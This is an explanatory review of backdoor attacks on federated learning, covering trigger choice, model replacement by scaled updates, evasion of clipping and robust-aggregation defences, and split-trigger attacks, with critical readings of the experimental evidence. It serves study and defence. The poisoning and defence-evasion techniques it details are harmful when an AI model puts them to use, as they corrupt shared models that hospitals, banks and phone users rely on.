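# Trigger design and neuron selection in backdoor attacks on federated learning

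## What is a backdoor attack on federated learning?

Federated learning lets many parties, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine-learning model without sharing their data. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the changed model to a central server, which merges the copies. In a backdoor attack, one or more participants train the shared model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to give an answer the attacker has chosen whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might read ordinary stop signs correctly but classify a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign.

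### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, developed at Google with phones in mind. Training runs in rounds. At the start of a round the server picks some of the participants, called clients, and sends them the current global model $w_t$. Client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples and ends up with a slightly different model, $w_{t+1}^k$, which it returns. The server then averages the returned models, counting each client in proportion to its data:

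$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n$ is the number of examples that all the round's clients hold together. The same rule looks more useful when written with updates, where an update $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ is the difference between what a client returns and what it received:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

The method became popular because it greatly reduces communication. On a next-word prediction task with posts from more than 500,000 authors, McMahan and colleagues' version needed 35 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when clients did only one training step per round.

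The server averages the weights of a neural network, which is made of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies every output of the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. The result, called the neuron's activation, becomes an input to the layer above. For a whole layer this is $a_i = \phi(W_i a_{i-1} + b_i)$, with the weights in $W_i$ and the constants in $b_i$. In an image classifier, the lower layers tend to react to edges and patches of colour, later ones combine these into shapes, and the last layer gives a score for each class. (Many papers call the layers nearest the output "deeper"; "upper" means the same thing.) Training nudges the weights, often millions of them, to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the correct labels.

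### Backdoors before federated learning

Backdoor attacks were studied on models trained centrally by a single party before they were studied in federated learning. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) stamped a trigger on copies of some training images, changed the labels of those copies, and trained the model as usual. With handwritten digits, one bright pixel in the corner was enough. Across all 90 combinations of a true digit and a false one, at most 0.09% of the triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. The error on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points, so testing the model on clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

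Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on American traffic signs. With a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger, the model classified 90.3% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model without the backdoor. The attack also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it note on it. In a traffic-sign model with a related backdoor, they found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons were in the last layer that scans the image for shapes.

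### What the attacker wants

A central attacker has two goals, accuracy on clean data and the wrong answer on triggered data. In federated learning there is a third, because a server may inspect what clients return: the malicious model should not stray far from the global model. Put together, the malicious client looks for weights $w$ that solve

$$\min_w \; L(w; D_{\text{clean}}) + \lambda\, L(w; D_{\text{trigger}}) + \rho\, \lVert w - w_t \rVert$$

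where $D_{\text{trigger}}$ contains triggered inputs that carry the label of the target class, the class the attacker wants the model to output. The numbers $\lambda$ and $\rho$ set how much the backdoor and the closeness matter. The terms pull against each other, since a stronger backdoor usually means a larger departure from $w_t$.

This objective has changed little. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) already had all three parts, though it measured distance from the other clients' average update in the previous round. *Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) keeps the three parts and adds a fourth, which pushes apart the network's internal responses to the clean and triggered versions of the same picture.

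Researchers judge a backdoor attack mainly by two measures. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary test inputs. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Including inputs that already belong to the target class would inflate this rate. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports an attack that failed completely but still scored 10%, because "bird" was the target class and a tenth of the test pictures were of birds.

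Two further measures are specific to federated learning. Persistence is how much of the attack's success remains after malicious clients stop taking part. The malicious acceptance rate is the share of malicious updates that a defence lets into the global model.

### What a malicious client can see and control

In the threat model described by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker who controls a client chooses its local data, training procedure and settings, can alter the weights before returning them, and can change tactics from one round to the next. The attacker cannot change how the server combines updates or interfere with the honest clients' data or training. Once the model is in use, the attacker has no special access to it and can only give it inputs, as any user can.

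The attacker also does not know what the honest clients are about to send, but it can guess. A client receives the global model every time the server selects it, and the difference between two global models shows roughly how the other clients have been changing the model. When Bhagoji and colleagues used such a guess in their attack, the global model's confidence in the false answer was 0.82 by the second round, instead of 0.63.

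Papers differ in how much more they assume the attacker knows. *STAR-FL* (2026) assumes the attackers know nothing about the server. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes the attacker knows the rule by which the server combines updates. *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker see every honest update before submitting its own. This is deliberately unrealistic, like the assumption in cryptography that the enemy knows the whole system. It is useful for testing a defence, since a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive weaker ones, but it would be a poor assumption for showing that an attack is a practical danger.

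A more important difference is the one between data poisoning and model poisoning. In data poisoning the attacker alters only the training data on a malicious client, which then trains exactly as the server expects; this is the *STAR-FL* setting. In model poisoning the attacker alters the training procedure or the returned weights directly. Model poisoning is the stronger of the two, and the early experiments made the gap look enormous. Bhagoji and colleagues gave one client out of ten 1,000 mislabelled copies of the picture they wanted misread, and the global model went on reading it correctly. Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in a word-prediction task with about 80,000 participants, needed 8 malicious ones to reach 50% success with model poisoning and, by their introduction, 400 with data poisoning. (Their results section gives 2.5% of participants for the latter, which would be nearer 2,000.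 Either way the gap is large.)

Those were crude forms of data poisoning, however, with fixed triggers that were not tailored to the model. Later attackers have done better by poisoning data alone, and Hu and colleagues consider such attacks the more realistic threat because they require so little of the attacker.

### Why one client's backdoor gets diluted

Plain data poisoning did so badly because averaging dilutes the malicious client's update. Suppose one of ten clients with equal amounts of data is malicious, and the backdoor needs a particular weight to go up by 1.0. The malicious client returns a model in which that weight has gone up by 1.0, the nine honest clients leave it unchanged, and the average goes up by only 0.1. Honest training in the following rounds may well undo that small change.

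The obvious remedy is to shout. If the malicious client multiplies its update by ten, it reports a change of 10.0, and the average moves by the full 1.0. Bagdasaryan and colleagues built this into an attack they called model replacement. The attacker trains a complete backdoored model $w^*$ and returns the update

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \gamma\,(w^* - w_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{n_{\text{mal}}}$$

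where $n_{\text{mal}}$ is the malicious client's number of examples. Averaging divides by exactly the factor that the attacker multiplied by, so the new global model is $w^*$ plus whatever the honest clients contributed. Near the end of training the honest updates mostly cancel out, and what remains is very nearly $w^*$.

One malicious client in one round was enough to plant a backdoor. In the image experiments, the attackers wanted the model to classify cars with racing stripes, green cars, or cars in front of a striped wall as birds. The backdoor's success rate jumped to almost 100% right after the attack and then declined, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Timing mattered a good deal in the word-prediction task, where backdoors from very early rounds disappeared quickly because the honest clients were still making large, similar changes to the model, which overwrote the backdoors.

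Enlarging a malicious update makes it easier to detect. If honest clients rarely move our weight by more than 1.0, a change of 10.0 stands out. The server can also counter the attack without identifying the attacker, by clipping, which shrinks every oversized update to a fixed limit. With a limit of 1.0, the attacker's 10.0 becomes 1.0 and the average moves by 0.1, so the attacker gains nothing by enlarging the update.

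In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested limits on the size of client updates, using handwritten digits and 30 clients per round, one of them always malicious. They measured size by the norm, which is the length of the vector containing all of an update's weight changes. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a norm below 2. With a limit of 3, the attacker's update could have a norm of only about 0.1 before it was scaled up, and the backdoor failed while accuracy on the main task hardly changed. A limit of 5 did not stop the backdoor.

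Model replacement remains a concern. *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat, whereas *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practical systems. Both views seem defensible, because a server that averages every update it receives is highly vulnerable to model replacement, but a sensible limit on update size mostly prevents it. Attackers who stay under that limit are harder to defend against.

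### Why a quiet attacker is hard to spot

Honest clients send different updates because they have different data, and this makes a quiet attacker harder to catch. Researchers call data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) when a client's examples are not a random sample of the whole. McMahan and colleagues built an extreme case by sorting images of digits and dividing them so that most clients had only two of the ten digits. A client with only 3s and 8s will pull the weights in a different direction from one with only 1s and 7s, even though both are honest.

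In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how well this hides an attacker. They divided CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, very unevenly among 100 clients, one of which was planting a backdoor with a pixel trigger. The malicious client's updates were, on average, slightly smaller than those of most honest clients, and their direction was unremarkable. The honest clients that detectors wrongly flagged tended to have large, variable updates. This result covers one attacker on one dataset, but it fits a common complaint in the recent literature. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* (2026) criticises a series of defences because honest updates under non-IID data differ in both direction and size, so a defence cannot easily tell whether an odd update comes from odd data or from an attack. Secure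 aggregation, cryptography that shows the server only the combined update, prevents the server from inspecting individual updates at all.

However, Fenaux and colleagues argue that a backdoor that barely departs from the honest updates is also weakly embedded, and that a server with a small clean dataset can train it away. So the attacker needs a change small enough to get past the server but strong enough to survive averaging and later training.

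### Making a small change count

If the size of the update is limited, the attacker needs a backdoor that takes a smaller change to the model, and the choice of trigger is one way to achieve this. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a word predictor to finish the phrase "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", which took an update with a norm of 53.3. With the same method, replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" lowered the norm to 26.7, while keeping "is" and replacing "delicious" with the rare word "palatable" raised it to 89.5. An attacker can go further and compute a trigger to which the current model already partly responds.

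The attacker must also choose which neurons and weights will carry the backdoor. An early result from Gu and colleagues suggested that this choice matters. When a user retrained their backdoored sign model to read Swedish signs, the new model got 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones right. Those figures fell to 68.3% and 45.1% when the attackers had first multiplied by 20 the weights leading into the neurons that responded to the trigger. Amplifying a few neurons could therefore make the backdoor much more damaging, though it also lowered clean accuracy. In federated learning, the attacker must also consider how honest clients will change those weights in later rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used this to explain why their word-prediction backdoors lasted. In their model, 94% of the weights represented individual words, and clients changed only the weights for words in their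 own data, so they mostly left the weights for a rare trigger phrase unchanged.

The attacker can also choose which layers to alter. If a few layers are enough to hold the backdoor, a malicious client can leave the others as honest training would have made them, and most of its update will look ordinary. The Swedish experiment suggests that some layers hold more of the backdoor than others. The user in that experiment kept the lower layers of Gu and colleagues' American model, which had been trained with randomly chosen false labels, and trained new upper layers from scratch. The American model had been right on only 1.3% of triggered signs, while the user's model was right on 61.6%, so replacing the upper layers removed most of the damage. Some of it remained in the lower layers, where the trigger neurons still fired.

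## Which fixed triggers do attackers choose, and does the choice matter?

A fixed trigger is a pattern or feature that the attacker chooses before training and then keeps. The benchmark *BackFed* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which every malicious client uses the same pattern in every round. The trigger can be a few bright pixels, a striped wall in the background, a rare kind of picture or a hat on a road sign. It needs none of the calculation or coordination required when attackers compute a trigger from the model or split it among several clients.

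The choice of trigger matters. The best-supported finding is that a backdoor works better when honest clients hold few examples that contradict it. A trigger's colour and brightness also affect the success rate, sometimes by a few percentage points and sometimes by enough to make the attack fail. The explanations for those effects are mostly conjecture.

### Patches and blends

An attacker can add a pattern to any image by mixing the two, pixel by pixel:

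$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,d$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $d$ is an image of the pattern, and $m$ is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A mask value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and anything in between mixes them. Take a grey image of four pixels, where 0 is black and 255 is white:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 100\\ 100 & 50\end{pmatrix},\quad m = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad d = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 255\end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; x' = \begin{pmatrix}100 & 100\\ 100 & 255\end{pmatrix}$$

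This is a patch trigger because only the bottom-right pixel changes. With a mask value of 0.2 in that corner, the pixel would become 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 255 = 91, a much fainter mark. A blended trigger uses low mask values over a large area, which keeps the altered picture visually similar to the original, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025).

Patches are easy to make. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* describes an example where malicious clients change the first row of pixels in handwritten 0s and relabel them as 9s. A patch works on any picture, and honest clients' data will almost never contain it. However, once the model is in use, the attacker has to get the patch into the input, either by editing the image file or by sticking something on a real object, as Gu and colleagues did with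 their Post-it note.

The model can also learn the wrong association from a patch. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a pixel pattern by model replacement, the malicious client needed 20,000 clean training images to keep the model from classifying most pictures as birds. For their backdoors based on natural features, 640 were enough.

### Natural features

A semantic trigger is a meaningful feature of the scene, such as the colour of a car, so the attacker doesn't have to edit the input. Bagdasaryan and colleagues describe an attacker who wants cars to recognise a certain advertisement as a stop sign. A backdoor makes every existing copy of the advertisement a trigger, whereas without one the attacker would have to visibly alter hundreds of billboards.

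Anybody can set off such a backdoor by accident. An attacker who wants more control can choose a feature that rarely appears by chance, such as an unusual pair of glasses. In text, the trigger can be the beginning of a sentence, as in the pasta example.

Among the natural features used as triggers, striped walls worked better than green cars. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest that green cars were closer to the honest clients' data, so honest training was more likely to overwrite that backdoor, but they did not test this explanation. The dataset contained only 30 green cars and 12 cars in front of striped walls. They measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures per feature, so the difference could easily come from which pictures were held out.

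Their word predictor showed a similar pattern. The backdoor that completed the common phrase "like driving" with "Jeep" faded faster than most, though it still worked for more than 20 rounds. But "Jeep" is also a fairly rare word, and backdoors with rare endings tended to fade faster too, so we can't tell from this example how much the common phrase contributed.

### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, built their attack around rarity. An edge-case trigger is a kind of input that a normal model would usually classify correctly but that seldom turns up in anyone's data. Formally, every example $x$ in the attacker's set has

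$$P(x) \le p$$

for some small $p$ above zero, where $P$ is the distribution of ordinary inputs. They exclude $p = 0$ because inputs from completely outside the distribution are easier to detect.

Some attacks use the whole input as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to add anything to it. Examples include labelling photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records as 1s, and positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

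Wang and colleagues tested the attack on five image and text tasks, with between 200 and 80,000 simulated clients. At first only the attacker held the rare examples. The team then gave honest clients half of these examples, and later 90%, with the correct labels. In all five tasks the attack weakened as the honest clients' share grew, although it was still fairly strong when they held half.

This is better evidence than the comparison between walls and green cars, because the trigger stayed the same. But the attacker had fewer examples whenever the honest clients had more, which may explain part of the decline. Still, it makes sense that a client who trains on Southwest planes labelled "airplane" would counteract a client who labels them "truck".

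Rarity also made data poisoning much more useful. Plain poisoning had done badly in the earlier experiments, but with edge-case triggers it could plant a backdoor, at least against plain averaging and some defences. (The malicious clients needed some ordinary pictures too, since training on rare ones alone gave a weak attack.)

A filter that rejects unusual updates to block edge-case triggers can also stop the model from learning from unusual but legitimate data. Wang and colleagues divided the Southwest pictures between the attacker and ten honest clients, and had the server use Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to the others. Krum never selected an update from the attacker or from any of those ten clients.

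### Why a distinctive trigger may need a smaller change

Part of the same paper's theory helps to explain why contrast with ordinary data could matter. Suppose the attacker changes the weights of one layer by $\Delta W$. Let $a_c$ be the activations that reach this layer for a clean input, and $a_t$ those for a triggered one. The attacker wants to leave the layer's output for the clean input alone and shift its output for the triggered input by some amount $s$:

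$$\Delta W\, a_c = 0, \qquad \Delta W\, a_t = s$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives $\Delta W (a_t - a_c) = s$, and therefore

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert \ge \frac{\lVert s \rVert}{\lVert a_t - a_c \rVert}$$

If the required shift has size 2 and the two sets of activations are 4 apart, the weights must change by at least 0.5. If the activations are only 0.5 apart, the weights must change by at least 4. A trigger that barely changes the activations therefore requires a large update, which a server can clip or detect.

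The inequality also suggests why it might help for the trigger to overlap with features the network already uses. If the trigger already pushes the output towards the target class, the remaining shift $s$ is smaller. This is only a guide, because the argument covers one layer of a simple network, requires the clean outputs to stay exactly the same, and ignores how honest clients later change the weights.

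### Weak triggers in training, strong ones in use

A trigger's strength is an easy way to vary its contrast. Shokri Kalisa (2023), in *Unmasking the Power of Trigger Intensity in Federated Learning*, a master's thesis from Delft, used different strengths during training and testing. The thesis adds the trigger to the image instead of mixing it in with a mask:

$$x' = x + \delta\, t$$

Here $t$ is the pattern and $\delta$ is its strength. Most experiments used a wave-like pattern across the whole image. One client out of 1,000 or 3,000 was malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. All clients had similar data, which is easier to work with than the non-IID data of most real systems.

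A backdoor trained with a strong trigger often failed when the test trigger was weaker. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a backdoor trained at strength 100 succeeded about 40% of the time at strength 60 and never at strength 20. Backdoors on Tiny ImageNet, which has slightly larger pictures, were much less sensitive to the change in strength. This matters for physical triggers because fog or poor light can make a sticker look fainter than it did in the training pictures.

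Backdoors trained at trigger strengths as low as 10 and tested at 100 reached a success rate of about 100% on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, the rate was about 50% after training at strength 20, and training at 10 produced no working backdoor, so a training trigger can be too weak for the model to learn.

Training with a weaker trigger usually brought a modest gain over using one strength throughout, for instance from 93% to 98% on CIFAR-100. It also made the backdoor last longer on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, where the success rate stayed above 50% for 173 rounds after the attacker stopped, instead of 125. Shokri Kalisa measured persistence on only this dataset because the others would have taken too long.

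The proposed explanation is that a few neurons learn to respond to the weak trigger and then respond much more to the strong one. This is plausible because if a neuron's weights on the trigger add up to 0.1, a trigger of strength 10 adds 1 to the neuron's total input, and a trigger of strength 80 adds 8.

Shokri Kalisa looked for such neurons in CIFAR-10 models. When the trigger strength was 10 in training and 80 in testing, a small separate group of activations appeared between 40 and 60. With these strengths reversed, most activations were close to zero. But this comparison changes both strengths at once, and a brighter test trigger would probably produce larger activations regardless of the training strength. A model trained and tested at 80 would have been a better control.

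Weak training triggers also put the attacker at a disadvantage by making malicious updates differ more from honest ones. The measured difference in direction was about 0.08 at a training strength of 3 and about 0.03 at 15. That fits the inequality, since a fainter trigger leaves the activations closer together and so requires a larger change to the weights. The thesis offers another explanation, that a model which can't pick up the trigger starts to connect ordinary features of the original class with the target class, but it tests neither explanation.

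### Objects that fit the scene

A corner patch looks out of place, so some attackers use an object that could plausibly be in the scene. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath and colleagues used an image-editing model to add a small blue cap just above stop signs, and sunglasses to photographs of faces. The malicious clients labelled the altered stop signs as another traffic sign, and the people in sunglasses as having black hair. Two of the eight clients were malicious, which is a large share.

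The cap and the sunglasses both worked as triggers. With ordinary backdoor training and plain averaging, the cap succeeded 96.6% of the time, and the sunglasses 77.2% or 91.6%, depending on the network. When the server switched to MultiKrum, which averages only the updates closest to the others, the cap's success rate fell to 63.4%. Adding the training terms that separate clean from triggered pictures and keep the update small raised the success rate to 98.4%, but clean accuracy dropped from 96.7% to 92.5%.

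Herath and colleagues conclude that testing only with corner patches can underestimate the danger. They may be right, but they report no run with a corner patch under the same conditions. They vary the training method and keep the same natural trigger, so their results show that a backdoor triggered by a natural object can evade some defences, but not that it does so better than one triggered by a patch.

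### Colour

A follow-up isolated one property of such objects. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, trained a model to recognise black, blond, brown and grey hair, with ten clients, two of them malicious. Each client had 1,000 images. The triggers were masks and sunglasses in black or white, and the attack tried to turn black hair into blond or blond into black. These are the attack success rates, in per cent, with standard deviations:

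| Trigger and attack | Black, plain averaging | White, plain averaging | Black, MultiKrum | White, MultiKrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, black hair to blond | 84.7 ± 11.1 | 91.7 ± 2.1 | 71.8 ± 35.5 | 86.1 ± 11.1 |
| Mask, blond hair to black | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 91.3 ± 4.2 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 95.5 ± 0.8 |
| Sunglasses, black hair to blond | 87.9 ± 4.4 | 94.1 ± 2.3 | 90.1 ± 2.6 | 96.9 ± 2.2 |
| Sunglasses, blond hair to black | 96.6 ± 1.4 | 93.0 ± 1.1 | 97.7 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 1.2 |

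The MultiKrum runs also used the stronger training method from *Beyond Corner Patches*, so the two halves of the table differ in more than the defence. In all eight comparisons, white did better when the target was blond and black did better when the target was black. With plain averaging, the gap was between 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. Some of the gaps are uncertain, especially the one with a standard deviation of 35.5, but their direction is consistent.

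Herath and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of matching the trigger to the target class. That would fit the idea of overlap, since a network that has learned to associate pale areas with blond hair may need only a small push from a white mask. *SPA* (2025) similarly argues that optimised triggers beat fixed ones in its tests because a fixed patch produces features unlike those of the target class.

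But the colour experiment can't separate matching from contrast. When the attack turns black hair blond, a white trigger is closer to the target colour and also stands out more against the original hair. The same is true of a black trigger when the attack turns blond hair black. Turning both black and blond hair grey would help tell the two explanations apart.

### Fractal patterns and the network's architecture

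The best trigger may also depend on the network. In *Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used fractal patterns, which repeat similar shapes at several sizes and so contain both fine and coarse detail. A simple patch has a narrower range of detail. They simulated 100 clients with non-IID data, with ten taking part in each round.

The attack worked best on ResNet and DenseNet, whose connections let information skip layers. It did worse on VGG, where each layer feeds only the next, and on a vision transformer, which uses attention to relate parts of the picture to one another. On CIFAR-10, reaching 85% success required poisoning about 5% of the data for the ResNet and the DenseNet, and about 12% for the transformer.

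Wang and colleagues think that the extra paths help preserve the pattern as it passes through the network. To measure this, they divided a network's sensitivity to the fractal pattern by its sensitivity to an ordinary static trigger. Across architectures, this ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with attack success on CIFAR-10. That correlation is high, but it comes from only a handful of architectures that differ in many other ways, so it does not establish that the extra paths are the cause.

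In a more direct test on the same ResNet, replacing the fractal pattern with a static trigger lowered the attack's success rate from 89.2% to 72.5%. Dropping the attacker's method of choosing which clients to compromise lowered it more, to 68.3%. That method relies on measurements from a small test set that the server sends to the clients, which is an odd assumption for an attack.

There is also reason to be careful with all of these numbers, because the paper's conclusion describes a different attack, with triggers based on object edges, and gives a 94.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 that doesn't match the experiments. The idea that a trigger can suit one architecture better than another is reasonable, but it needs a cleaner test.

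## Does splitting a trigger among several attackers make it stronger?

When an attacker controls several clients, they can all train on the same trigger, or each can train on a different part of it. Experiments from November 2026 suggest that split attacks did better mostly because they used more malicious clients. Many researchers have believed that splitting itself makes a backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect. It does help in some cases, mainly when the pieces are far apart in the image, and it changes what the model learns.

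### The distributed backdoor attack

*DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the distributed backdoor attack. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the trigger was four white bars near the top-left corner, each one pixel high and four pixels wide. Each of four malicious clients added a different bar to some of its training images and labelled those images as 2s. No client trained on the whole trigger, but at test time the attacker used all four bars together, which worked better than any one bar.

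The same idea works outside images. In a loan-status prediction task, three malicious clients each set two of six features to values slightly above their normal maximum. When the six features normally mattered little for the prediction, the backdoor still succeeded 86% of the time after 20 rounds. With six important features, the success rate was zero.

Xie and colleagues compared their attack, which splits the trigger among several attackers, with one in which a single attacker uses the whole trigger. When the malicious clients took part in every round, the split attack had the higher success rate on all four datasets. To test persistence, they had each attacker send one update, multiplied by 100. On MNIST, the split backdoor still succeeded 89% of the time fifty rounds later, compared with 21% for the single attacker's backdoor.

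The claim that the split attack is stealthy rested mainly on its better results against two defences, RFA and FoolsGold. RFA replaces the average with an approximate geometric median, which gives outliers less influence, and FoolsGold gives less weight to clients that repeatedly send similar updates. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, the split attack reached 92% success by round 30, compared with 3% for the single attacker. But FoolsGold gave each of the four attackers about as much weight as it gave the single one, so together they had about four times the influence. This explanation, which Xie and colleagues gave themselves, has more to do with the number of attackers than with splitting the trigger.

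### Attacks that built on it

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, wanted the backdoor to last longer. In their full combination backdoor attack (FCBA), each malicious client gets a different combination of pieces. They leave out the empty combination and the whole trigger, so a trigger with $m$ pieces needs

$$M = 2^m - 2$$

malicious clients. Four pieces need 14 clients: four with a single piece, six with a pair and four with a triple. The pairs and triples are meant to help the model learn how the pieces go together.

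After 120 rounds of honest training, FCBA still succeeded 99.5% of the time on MNIST, 79.5% on CIFAR-10 and 57.8% on German traffic signs. The figures for the original distributed attack were 64.6%, 70.7% and 1.0%. Liu and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels, but used 14 attackers for FCBA and four for the older attack. When they spread the older attack over 14 poisoned rounds, its backdoor lasted longer, but also spreading it over 14 clients had no clear effect. They did not test 14 clients that each used the whole trigger.

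FCBA also becomes impractical as the number of pieces grows. Feng, Lai and colleagues point out in *SADBA* (2025) that nine pieces would require 510 malicious clients, more than half of a federation of 1,000. Their attack shares the combinations evenly among however many clients the attacker controls, even if there is only one. It also chooses where to put the trigger in each image, which images to poison and how intensively each malicious client trains. On Fashion-MNIST, with four pieces, it kept a 49% success rate after 50 rounds, compared with 31% for FCBA. Because the attack combines all these changes, we can't tell how much sharing the combinations contributed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the attack adapts less well when the clients' data are extremely uneven.

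In *FedTrojan*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the need for close cooperation between attackers. Each attacker chooses its own trigger from natural features and trains a model that behaves normally even when that trigger is present. The partial backdoors form a complete one only when the server combines the models, and the combined trigger then activates it. Chang and colleagues report that this attack performed much better than earlier ones, both with plain averaging and with rules designed to resist malicious updates. If the partial backdoors are inactive on their own, testing one client's model would reveal very little.

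### Two changes at once

The original comparison changed both the trigger and the number of attackers. In the MNIST experiments, a malicious client put its trigger on 20 of the 64 images in each training batch. A single attacker with the 16-pixel trigger altered 20 × 16 = 320 pixels per batch. Four attackers, each with a 4-pixel bar, also altered 4 × 20 × 4 = 320 pixels in total per batch. But they poisoned 80 images instead of 20, and sent the server four malicious updates instead of one.

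Xie and colleagues partly addressed this in an appendix, where the single attacker injected the backdoor as many times as the split attack did, with proportionally fewer poisoned images each time. When they lowered the share of poisoned images in each batch, the split attack did better on the loan data and MNIST, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. When they instead gave the single attacker a smaller part of its dataset each time, the split backdoor lasted longer.

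Splitting a trigger could also weaken the attack. Wang and colleagues, who developed the fractal triggers, argue that each client in a split attack contributes a weaker signal, so these attacks often need more poisoning or more time.

Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors planted by several clients. None of the studies had compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger, so Lian and colleagues ran that comparison themselves. They chose four clients out of 100 and tested three attacks:

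- One of the four attacks with the whole trigger, and the other three train honestly.
- All four attack with the whole trigger.
- All four attack, each with one piece.

The data and the server's choice of clients stayed the same across the three attacks. Let $S_1$, $S_4$ and $S_{\text{split}}$ be their success rates. The older comparison measured the left side of this equation, while the new experiment measured both terms on the right:

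$$S_{\text{split}} - S_1 = (S_4 - S_1) + (S_{\text{split}} - S_4)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of adding attackers, and the second is the effect of splitting the trigger.

In the main setting, the clients had non-IID data and the server picked ten of them at random in each round. Over 200 rounds, a single attacker would send about 20 malicious updates on average, and four attackers about 80. Lian and colleagues then removed the malicious clients and continued training for another 100 rounds. They repeated each comparison with five random seeds, which determined, among other things, how the data were divided and which clients the server picked.

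The study had 875 runs across nine combinations of dataset and network. The main experiment had 510 runs. Lian and colleagues added the other 365 after seeing the main results and treat them as exploratory.

### More attackers explain most of the advantage

These are the average attack success rates in the main setting, in per cent. In each cell, the first number was measured at the end of the attack and the second 100 honest rounds later.

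| Dataset and network | One attacker, whole trigger | Four attackers, whole trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 86.7 / 81.6 | 99.3 / 97.5 | 100.0 / 100.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 63.9 / 62.3 | 97.8 / 96.1 | 99.4 / 98.2 |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 41.5 / 18.4 | 92.0 / 67.3 | 36.0 / 29.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional network | 29.9 / 19.0 | 94.4 / 79.3 | 40.6 / 25.3 |
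| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.5 / 17.2 | 87.0 / 53.2 | 86.4 / 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-11 | 46.3 / 23.7 | 81.1 / 60.8 | 75.4 / 44.3 |

The ResNet-18 row shows how the older comparison could mislead. After 100 honest rounds, the split attack was 26.4 points ahead of the single attacker, but that lead came from adding attackers, which contributed 36.0 points. Splitting the trigger reduced the lead by 9.6 points.

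Adding attackers raised the success rate with every seed in all 30 comparisons that Lian and colleagues made. The average gain ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. The largest gain came with 14 attackers instead of one. The largest gain with four attackers was 64.6 points.

Splitting the trigger had a less consistent effect. It raised the success rate slightly on the simple networks, where the rate was already close to 100%, and lowered it sharply on the small convolutional networks, which scan the image with small filters. Much of that drop occurred because Lian and colleagues had chosen a local training length that worked for the whole trigger but was often too short for the pieces. When the malicious clients trained three times as long, the split attack caught up with the whole-trigger attack. On MNIST, it was 8.7 points ahead after 100 honest rounds, although the difference ranged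 from −22 to +21 points across seeds.

Lian and colleagues also repeated the persistence test on CIFAR-10, with enlarged updates in four separate rounds. They did not copy all of the original training settings, but they saw the same pattern. After 100 honest rounds, the split backdoor was 8.5 points ahead of an attacker who had injected once, while four attackers with the whole trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that same attacker. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four, and so also beat the split attack. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 result in the original appendix.

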